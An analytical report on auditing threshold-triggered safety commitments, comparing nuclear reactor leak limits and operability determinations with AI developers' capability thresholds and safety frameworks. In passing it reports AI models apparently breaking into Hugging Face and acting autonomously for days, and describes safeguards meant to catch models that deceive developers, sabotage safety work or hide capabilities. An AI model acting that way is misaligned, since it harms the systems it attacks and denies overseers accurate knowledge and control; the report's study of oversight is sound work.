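# Auditing Safety Commitments That Take Effect at a Threshold the Operator Assesses Itself

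## What threshold-triggered safety commitments are and how they fail

A threshold-triggered safety commitment is a promise, or a legal duty, to take a stated action once some quantity or ability reaches a stated level. Nuclear plants, refineries, mines, banks and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all work under such commitments. Often the operator, the company that runs the hazardous activity, also takes the measurement and decides whether the activity has reached the level. The commitment can then fail without a visible breach. If the activity reaches the level but the operator never concludes that it has, the operator doesn't take the action, and an outsider can't tell this apart from a case where the activity stayed safely below the level.

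Leak limits at nuclear reactors are one example of a threshold-triggered safety commitment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model operating rules for one common reactor design, limits cooling water leakage from unidentified sources to one gallon a minute. If the leak exceeds that rate, the operator has four hours to bring it back within the limit. An operator who cannot do so must have the reactor shut down and in hot standby within a further six hours, and in a cooler state within twelve. Plant staff calculate the leak rate by tracking the water entering and leaving the cooling system and counting what is missing as leakage. They typically do this calculation, called a water balance, every 72 hours.

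OpenAI makes the same kind of promise in its *Preparedness Framework*. It will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of certain dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For biology and chemistry, High means roughly that the model gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models. Such a level is called a capability threshold, and a published policy that ties safeguards to these thresholds is called a safety framework.

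### The parts of a commitment and who controls them

Both examples have the same six parts. Somebody measures or judges an indicator, compares it with a threshold, and records a determination of whether the indicator has reached it. If it has, a response is due by a deadline, and somebody has to write a report.

| Part | Reactor leak limit | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Leak rate from a water balance, which the operator performs | Test results, from tests that the developer chooses and mostly runs |
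| Threshold | One gallon a minute, fixed in the licence | A description in words, which the developer writes and can rewrite |
| Determination | The operator decides | The developer's leadership decides, on internal advice |
| Response | Reduce the leak or shut down, as the licence requires | Safeguards that the developer selects and judges sufficient |
| Deadline | Four hours, then six and twelve, fixed in the licence | Before release, on a date the developer sets |
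| Report | The operator notifies the NRC where the rules call for it | The developer publishes findings with a release |

Reactor operators control little beyond the indicator and the determination. They propose their own technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets limits such as the leak rate. But the federal regulation, the eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires those limits to follow from the plant's safety analysis and allows the NRC to add to them. For the most critical variables, it requires automatic devices, rather than people, to make the determination and correct the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. If the reactor passes a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. For determinations that do fall to the operator, the NRC's *Operability Guidance* describes a formal process, the "operability determination",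 for assessing whether required equipment still complies with the specifications.

The reactor rules also require action when the operator cannot tell whether leakage has crossed the limit. If the monitor on the containment sump, where leaked water collects, breaks down, staff must run the water balance every 24 hours and repair the monitor within 30 days. If every required leak monitor fails, the operator must immediately follow the general rule for a plant outside its permitted conditions, which leads to shutdown.

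An AI developer controls all six parts, except where a law has intervened. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends to top leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The closest equivalent to the reactor rule about broken monitors is precautionary activation, in which the developer has not found that the model reached the threshold but carries out the response because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, for cyberattack. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements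 and continued testing. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had determined that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

### Why operators assess themselves

The reasons for leaving the measurement to the operator are practical. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in knowledge between the people who implement a framework and nearly everyone else, including the company's own board and senior managers. Outsiders need access to close that gap, and giving it to them is risky. A reviewer might see security weaknesses, or information that could help someone steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web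 Services insider spotted a misconfiguration during a cloud security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

Outside checks also cost money. Reviewers charge fees, employees sit through interviews, and lawyers supervise what the company hands over. Part of that cost is the same for a review of any size, so it burdens small developers most. Frequency is also a problem at reactors, since no inspectorate would want to run a water balance at every plant every three days.

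These are good reasons for the operator to run the assessments, but weaker reasons for letting it make the final decision on whether the threshold has been crossed. Banks, nuclear plants and airlines also have secrets and tight budgets, yet Homewood and colleagues point out that third-party compliance reviews are common in all three industries.

The operator that decides whether a threshold has been crossed also bears the burden of responding. A nuclear operator can't sell electricity from a reactor in hot standby. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. Competition adds to this burden. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.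 These incentives can affect the assessment even if nobody lies, because a team has more reason to repeat a test when the result is just over the threshold than when it is just under.

Operators do sometimes make decisions that are inconvenient for them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Astra is another case. But in each case the developer had safeguards it could add and could then release the model, so these cases are weak evidence of what an operator would do if a model reached the threshold and the necessary safeguards did not exist.

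### Six kinds of quiet failure

A quiet failure occurs when a required response does not happen and nothing in the public record shows it. Such failures are hard to find, so several of the examples here identify where a failure could occur, without proof that one did. Some of the examples come from Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its own framework.

1. The operator did not measure the indicator. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month interval ran out, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that its policy called for. A more contested case concerns Google, whose framework promises evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material gain in performance. In 2026 an updated Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored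 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the tests of the earlier model applied and then that Google had run additional ones, according to modelrepublic, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Whether Google owed new tests at all depends on what counts as a material gain, and that is for Google to decide.

2. The operator measured it in a way that reads low. AI testers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do elicitation, and a half-hearted effort gives a low score. Some of Anthropic's 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A reactor operator could get a low reading through bookkeeping: water from a known source counts against a limit of ten gallons a minute instead of one, so a wrong guess about the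 source makes the unidentified leak look smaller.

3. The operator judged the result to be below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks so as not to rely on that judgement alone. The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the reactor vessel's head by 2002, is the standard example of how wrong such a judgement can go.

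4. The operator changed the threshold or its scope. After the three-day overrun Anthropic extended its test interval to six months, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it took sophisticated insiders out of the scope of one of its security standards. A revision can be an improvement, and Anthropic logs its changes in public: nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The danger is a threshold that moves while a model is close to it, so that the response never falls due and the record shows no breach.

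5. The operator carried out only part of the response. OpenAI's pause on Astra applied to activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements. To confirm that the pause was complete, an auditor would need a list of everything anyone was doing with the model, and only OpenAI could supply it.

6. The operator did not report the event. Under the nuclear regulation some missed conditions call for a written report to the NRC and others only for a record that the plant keeps, so the operator also has to judge which is which. What the public knows of Anthropic's 2024 lapses comes from Anthropic's own account.

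An early failure hides the later ones. An operator that never takes the measurement has no determination to record and no event to report, so its file looks the same as that of a plant with no leak.

### Compliance audits and adequacy reviews

To find such failures, a compliance audit independently checks whether the operator did what its commitment says. An adequacy review checks whether the commitment, if kept, would be enough to keep the risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, but they use "review" when the standard is voluntary and say that "audit" typically implies a legal obligation. That difference in wording matters less now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

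A compliance auditor should pass a reactor that leaks 0.9 gallons of water a minute from unidentified sources, because the limit is one gallon, provided that none of it comes through the pressure boundary, where the limit is zero. Whether the one-gallon limit is low enough to reveal a dangerous crack in time is a question of adequacy. After Davis-Besse, the NRC's action plans included an assessment of whether different leakage requirements would make reactors safer. Conversely, Anthropic's three-day overrun was a clear compliance failure that, by the company's own assessment, posed minimal risk.

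The vaguer the threshold, the harder it is to keep the two apart. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that AI safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, adds that frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. To decide whether a developer "sufficiently minimised" a risk, an auditor has to judge how much risk is acceptable rather than work through a checklist, and the operator's view will probably differ.

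### AI safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy set out capability levels and matching safeguards. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023.

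In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. The number of companies with a published framework more than doubled in 2025, and that December METR counted twelve. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development.

Until then, a developer that ignored its framework was mostly breaking a promise rather than a law. Legislators have since begun to change this, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and signatories to its supporting code of practice, published in 2025, define risk tiers that must be measurable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed, and South Korea has its own law with requirements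 for "high-impact" systems. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say in detail how such laws would affect companies' practices.

Developers have meanwhile been revising their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Constantin reported that OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August, after OpenAI models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Astra had neared the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the same two events as reasons for urgency about monitoring and containment. These revisions matter to an auditor as much as the statutes do, because a law that binds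 a developer to its own framework covers only the promises still in it.

External assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "remain limited", according to Bengio and colleagues, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. They also found no established pre-release mechanism for validating a developer's decision that the risk is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors with deep access to non-public information, so that the public does not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework".

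A few developers have agreed to some outside review. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission compliance reviews. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer. Both arrangements depend on policies that the developers wrote and can revise.

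## Turning the written commitment into testable conditions

Before asking the operator for any records, an auditor rewrites the commitment as a list of testable conditions. Each condition restates one clause so that evidence can show whether the operator met it. A complete condition specifies an indicator, a number or other criterion, a deadline, a responsible person and the evidence that should exist. Auditors who read the operator's files first tend to adopt the operator's interpretation of the text, and that interpretation may be all that is in dispute.

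### Technical specifications as a model

The technical specifications of a US reactor are about as detailed as a safety commitment gets. Each entry begins with a limiting condition for operation, the state the plant must stay in while it runs, such as the one-gallon limit on unidentified leakage. A table then lists the ways the plant can fall outside that state and gives each one a required action, such as bringing the leak back within the limit, and a completion time, such as four hours. If staff miss the completion time, another row requires them to shut the plant down and sets completion times for doing so. Separate surveillance requirements set out which measurements staff must take and how often, such as a water balance every 72 hours.

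The supporting text matters as much as the numbers. The NRC's model specifications define "unidentified leakage" once, at the front, and use it in that sense throughout. Their administrative section assigns command of the control room to a named post. If staff miss a scheduled measurement and don't make it up within a limited grace period, the specifications treat the plant as outside the limiting condition itself, so an operator gains nothing by skipping measurements.

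Another rule lets staff extend most measurement intervals by up to 25%. This settles in advance how late a measurement can be, a question AI developers have had to argue about afterwards. Anthropic's 2024 tests, which were three days late on a three-month interval, would have been well within that tolerance.

The reactor model also has a weakness. The completion time starts when staff discover the problem, so late discovery postpones the deadline. At a reactor, the measurement interval limits this delay, since the next water balance is due within 90 hours of the last, even with the 25% extension. If a commitment's clock starts at discovery and nothing fixes how often the operator must measure, the delay has no limit.

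### Rewriting a clause

The auditor copies the clause word for word, with its version number and effective date, then splits it into separate conditions wherever "and", "or" or "unless" joins two parts and one could be true while the other is false. For each condition, the auditor fills in the five entries, leaving blank any that the text doesn't supply.

For each blank, the auditor asks the operator which definition staff used and when they wrote it down. A definition written before the event can fill the blank, but the auditor should record a later one as only an argument about what the clause should have meant. The auditor then returns the whole list to the operator for correction before anyone looks at the results, because people are more candid about what a sentence means when they don't yet know which meaning suits them.

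Some AI commitments need almost no rewriting to become testable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's past safety goals, includes one from February 2026 about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The goal was to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. The evidence would be a report comparing the two sets of findings. In October Anthropic marked the goal complete, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September.

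The goal had an indicator, a criterion, a date and a document, but an auditor would still have questions. The goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, while Anthropic describes a comparison on its biological weapons safeguards, so an auditor should ask whether the chemical safeguards were compared too. The test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves Anthropic to decide how a few serious jailbreaks weigh against many minor ones. Anthropic also classes its roadmap goals as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing the date would not have been a breach.

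Capability thresholds are harder to turn into testable conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for automated research and development (R&D), which a developer reaches when AI does enough of the research to speed up AI progress sharply. The threshold is met by either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The table breaks down the second condition.

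| Entry | What the clause supplies | What the auditor still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The pace of improvement in "AI aggregate capabilities", observed or expected | Which index, over which months? Whose forecast? |
| Criterion: pace | Double the pace expected without significant AI contributions, and double the fastest such pace over at least three model generations | What are the two baseline figures? Does the central estimate count, or the top of the range? |
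| Criterion: cause | It is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration | Who judges that, and on what evidence? |
| Deadline | None of its own; a Risk Report every three to six months discusses whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds | How soon after new data must somebody decide? |
| Responsible person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve each Risk Report | Can either declare the threshold met between reports? |
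| Evidence | The Risk Report, published with redactions | Where are the data and forecasts behind it? |

Anthropic illustrates this clause with an example. If ordinary progress multiplies a model's effective scale by nine in a year, a doubled pace multiplies it by 81, because two years of growth fit into one. Anthropic also corrected the clause's wording in April 2026, explaining that readers could have taken the February text to mean either that AI doubled the rate of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. The April text specifies the rate of progress.

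Later figures show how much the result depends on that choice. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November findings from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, while benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier pace. Anthropic would be far past the threshold if the February sentence refers to productivity and the self-reports are accurate, but almost exactly at it if the sentence refers to progress.

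The policy also has no rule for choosing a figure within an uncertain estimate such as METR's, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic has not doubled its pace on the central estimate, but the upper end is well above a doubling. METR's baseline, the pace before October 2025, also differs slightly from the pair of baselines in the policy. The same difficulty affected an earlier report. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. Both can be right, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two.

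The word "expect" in the clause also needs a test. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had determined it had met the threshold. It said it had relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But an auditor who had tested only the observed half of the clause would have reported that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

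A rewritten condition might require the Responsible Scaling Officer to record, within 30 days of the first internal use of a new model, whether capabilities on a named index have grown over the past year, or are currently forecast to grow, at twice a stated baseline rate or more. The test would use the upper end of the 95% interval, and the record would include the data, the forecast and the signed decision. Using the upper end is cautious, and Anthropic might prefer the central estimate. Either would be testable if the company chose it before seeing the results. The judgement about cause needs a separate condition.

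### Sorting the clauses of three AI frameworks

The same exercise sorts the clauses in three developers' texts into those an auditor can test as written, those that need an internal definition first, and those that no evidence could settle. The examples below come from Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026).

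| Developer | Testable as written | Testable only with an internal definition | Untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees | Publish a risk analysis on releasing a "significantly more capable" model | "Broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risk |
| OpenAI | At Critical, halt development until the company has specified the standards it must meet | Decide whether a model can exploit flaws "of all severity levels" | Have "sufficiently minimised" the risk before deployment |
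| Google DeepMind | Make an explicit determination of whether a risk is acceptable | Apply "Security Level 2+" to misuse risks | Make the response to an early-warning level "proportionate" |

Before testing Anthropic's policy, an auditor has to set aside the policy's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has not promised to follow these unilaterally, so failing to meet them would not breach its commitments. They contain much of the strictest language, such as the recommendation that a developer should be able to stop even its own chief executive from getting around its usage rules.

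The remaining commitments are strongest on procedure. A Risk Report must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The board must receive quarterly updates on staff reports of possible non-compliance. Anthropic must publish any change to the policy by the day it takes effect. An auditor can check all of this by comparing dates in a few documents. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This deadline is weaker than it looks, because the 30 days don't start until someone makes the determination. The reactor rules have the same weakness, but their 72-hour measurement limits it.

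Anthropic has supplied part of the internal definitions that its weapons thresholds need. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce human expertise. Footnotes describe the users as a team with, for example, millions of dollars, and say the experts they would otherwise need number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A panel of specialists could work with these definitions. The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is much less specific. It covers systems that are "highly relied on" and have "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge, such that serious sabotage is "plausible". Anthropic concedes that it can't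 yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

The policy also makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about its meaning and for approving development and deployment decisions. Because the same person interprets the clause and applies it, an auditor has good reason to ask for written, dated interpretations.

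OpenAI's framework has a different problem. Its most important threshold is long, and its parts are hard to pin down. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, describes the Critical level for cyberattack, which a model reaches either by independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed that line. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, thought so too on a plain reading, but saw room for dispute in the phrase "of all severity levels". The flaws the models used might not have included the most severe class, such as one giving control over the core of an operating system. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had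 met the threshold, it summarised the test in plainer words that did not mention severity. An auditor would want to know which version OpenAI's staff had applied.

The commitment, as Nolan quotes it, is also unclear about when development can resume after reaching Critical. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, took this to mean that OpenAI must put the safeguards in place before development continues. On the quoted words alone, though, writing the standard down might be enough. An auditor should get OpenAI to choose one reading before checking whether the halt ended properly.

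An auditor could check OpenAI against more than one text. The second version of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company announced that it was working on a rewrite. Most of the current document goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) had also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The newer document has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. An auditor working for a regulator needs to establish which document the company is answerable for under each law, and whether a model could be above a threshold in one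 document but below the corresponding threshold in the other.

Some of OpenAI's most testable statements are in neither document. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also describes monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools, and OpenAI considers training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach. An auditor could check each of these practices against logs. According to the same post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" by its Safety Advisory Group. Because "may" makes this review optional, no record could show a breach. Changing "may" to "must" would give an auditor a condition to test.

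Google DeepMind's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) updated an earlier post to announce Tracked Capability Levels, which models reach sooner. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, reaching a tracked level triggers a "proportionate" process of assessment and mitigation. An auditor could check that a process began, but whether it was proportionate is a matter of opinion unless the company has written down what it does at each level. The security clause is easier to audit. Security Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to an existing standard from the research organisation RAND, and an auditor who had the list of added measures could check each one.

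In all three frameworks, the easiest clauses to test concern dates, documents and reviews. The capability thresholds, which determine whether the main safeguards are due, nearly all rest on definitions that the developer holds.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The best-scoring developer could therefore have raised its score by nearly half by copying its competitors, and a little under half of what SaferAI looks for was missing from all 12 frameworks.

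SaferAI scored how good the frameworks are as risk management, which is mostly a matter of adequacy. This is broader than what an auditor checks, and a framework could score badly while containing testable promises. The scores also predate several changes. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, Google DeepMind has added its tracked levels and raised its security standard, and OpenAI has published its governance document and begun its rewrite. A developer's old percentage is therefore not a reliable description of its present text. A revised framework would not necessarily score better. GovAI thought Anthropic's new Risk Reports and roadmap valuable for transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

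### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability for cyberattack. Under the Preparedness Framework, that level triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily in its own research. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety work or hides its capabilities.

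Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that this broke California's SB 53, which also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

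Rewriting the clause as testable conditions shows that the Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about how many triggers it contains. On the Midas Project's reading, it has one, which OpenAI itself declared met when it treated the model as High. An auditor would need only the date of that decision and evidence of which safeguards were running. On OpenAI's reading, the clause has two triggers, and the second, long-range autonomy, needs its own indicator and criterion. These would have to specify how many hours of independent work count as long-range, on what tasks, and with how much human help. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", with a user able to steer it as it works. That isn't the same as long-range autonomy, but it is close enough that an auditor would want to see the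 test used to distinguish the two.

The clarification appeared alongside the release it excused, which also counts against OpenAI. The explanation may be sincere, but an auditor should hold the operator to the text as it stood when the duty would have arisen, unless internal records show that staff were already working to the narrower meaning. At least one outside reader had earlier read the text more broadly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind. It also criticized the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, so even an agreed trigger would not have settled how good the safeguards had to be.

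The dispute resumed in July with the Hugging Face breach. The models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days, and OpenAI was already treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, so the safeguards appeared to be required even on OpenAI's narrower reading. Johnson made this point to Nolan and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical, and pointed to a review it was conducting with outside advisers. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of internal deployments a good deal, and the rewrite of the framework may clarify the wording for future models, but neither change settles whether OpenAI owed the safeguards in February. The Midas Project's reading seems the more natural one on the text alone, but OpenAI's internal records from before the release would be better evidence than any reading of the text.

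### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gave its framework the kind of number that OpenAI's clause lacked. It set a limit of 50% on a benchmark that measures how often a model answers dishonestly, and then released a coding model that scored above it.

Anyone with the two figures could see that the score had passed the limit, which is a large advantage for a reader who worries about failures that go unnoticed. An auditor would still need to establish whether the limit applied to every model or only to general assistants, who had the authority to stop a release, and whether anyone had approved an exception before launch. If someone signed an exception under a rule that allowed exceptions, the auditor can examine that decision. Otherwise, the limit had no effect on the release.

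The limit is also strange. A model that answered dishonestly 49% of the time would pass, though whether the limit is strict enough is a question for an adequacy review. One could argue that a test of honesty in conversation is a poor guide to the dangers of a tool that writes code, in which case xAI set a precise limit on the wrong thing.

### When the precise measure is the wrong one

Developers make this objection about their own frameworks, and they have some evidence for it. Nobody yet knows which measurements best track the dangers of an AI model, so a number a company fixes early may commit it to a bad test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, prescribed the evaluations in advance, set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level. By October 2024 Anthropic had replaced all three with more general requirements.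 It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be needlessly strict, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer.

In a smaller episode from the same year, staff replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing whether a model could work autonomously. They used tasks that they thought tested the same ability better, which would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic later listed this among the instances where it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, because one could read the text as requiring a formal amendment first. By making the swap, the staff may well have both improved the safety assessment and broken the rule. Anthropic also downgraded a threshold that had made a model's ability to copy itself and adapt a trigger for stronger safeguards, after concluding that the ability, at the level first chosen, didn't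 warrant them.

On balance, GovAI prefers a company that admits its constraints to one that maintains commitments it won't follow in practice. A vague promise that the company will keep is better than a precise one that everyone expects it to drop under pressure.

This is a good argument against making a measure permanent, but a much weaker one against having a measure at all. Reactor limits change too, but the operator has to apply for a licence amendment, and the old limit binds until the NRC approves the new one. In 2024 Anthropic mostly replaced numbers with judgement, when it could have chosen better numbers or kept the old ones and set a date to review them. Its R&D threshold shows that it can refine a measure instead. Anthropic has revised that clause twice since February 2026 and made it more exact each time, even though it admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

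An auditor can therefore ask the operator to keep the threshold in words but commit to a specific test for a limited period, say six months. For that period, the operator names the test, the score that counts as reaching the threshold, and the person who may replace the test. If that person replaces it, the operator should record the reason and the results on both the old test and the new one. Anthropic's 2024 revision contained a requirement that would fit this arrangement, an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. An auditor could check that this case existed before release and that it listed the tests it relied on. Once a test is named, however, developers may start training models to do well or badly on it, and a short time limit only partly solves that problem.

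Some clauses cannot be made testable even this way. For example, if neither the text nor the operator's internal papers offer any way to tell whether sabotage by a model is "plausible", the auditor should record the condition as untestable and not make up a criterion. Making one up would be setting safety policy, which is the job of the operator or the regulator.

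## Checking how the operator decided the threshold was not reached

Once the conditions are fixed, the auditor can examine the operator's finding that the threshold was not reached. Such a finding usually leaves few records, because the operator can continue as before without telling the many people it would have to tell if it decided to act.

The auditor has to establish what evidence people had when the decision was made, who decided, which other explanations they considered, and whether they asked for proof that the threshold had been reached or proof that it hadn't. The auditor has to exclude evidence that arrived later, because whether the determination turned out to be right doesn't establish how carefully it was made.

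### Operability determinations at reactors

Staff at a US reactor may presume that equipment required by the technical specifications works, provided it keeps passing its routine tests. An operability determination begins when they find something wrong with it, such as a corroded pipe or a pump that vibrates too much. A senior licensed operator then decides whether there is still a reasonable expectation that the equipment could do its safety job. If so, the plant keeps running while engineers deal with the fault. If not, the operator declares the equipment inoperable, and the completion times in the specifications start to run.

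The NRC's guidance on these decisions has two rules that would suit other industries. The first is that equipment is either operable or inoperable, with no undetermined state, so a plant that no longer has a reasonable expectation that the equipment will work can't delay the decision by opening a study. The second is that staff may not argue that a weakened component is acceptable because the accident it guards against is unlikely. They have to assume the accident happens and explain why the component would still work. The operator therefore has the burden of proof as soon as a real doubt exists, although the standard it has to meet, a reasonable expectation, is well short of certainty.

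The procedure has a gap at the start because it applies only if somebody classes a finding as a possible defect in required equipment. If staff log the same finding as a cleaning job, the procedure doesn't require anyone to make a decision about it.

### Davis-Besse

Something close to that happened at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found that acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel in the vessel's head. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the pressure there, and it wasn't designed to do so. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. It had been seeping through the cracked nozzle for years, leaving the acid behind as it boiled away.

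In the two years before the discovery, the plant's unidentified leakage was a small fraction of the one-gallon limit, so the water balance that staff calculated every few days gave no alarm. A second limit allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, the metal wall of the cooling system, so any leak from a cracked nozzle would exceed it. But a water balance can't show where a leak is. Staff had to infer the location, and they attributed the deposits on the head to bolted flanges above it, where some leakage is permissible.

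The explanation was reasonable at first, because the flanges had leaked for years, but the signs it had to explain kept accumulating. Boric acid repeatedly clogged the air coolers inside the containment building, and crews had to keep cleaning them. Rust-coloured material began to clog the filters on a radiation monitor too, and the plant brought in extra air filters to reduce the clogging. During the refuelling shutdown of April 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits that had flowed out of openings around the vessel head. They repaired leaking flanges, removed only part of the deposits and restarted the reactor. Many of them believed that dry boric acid did little harm to hot steel.

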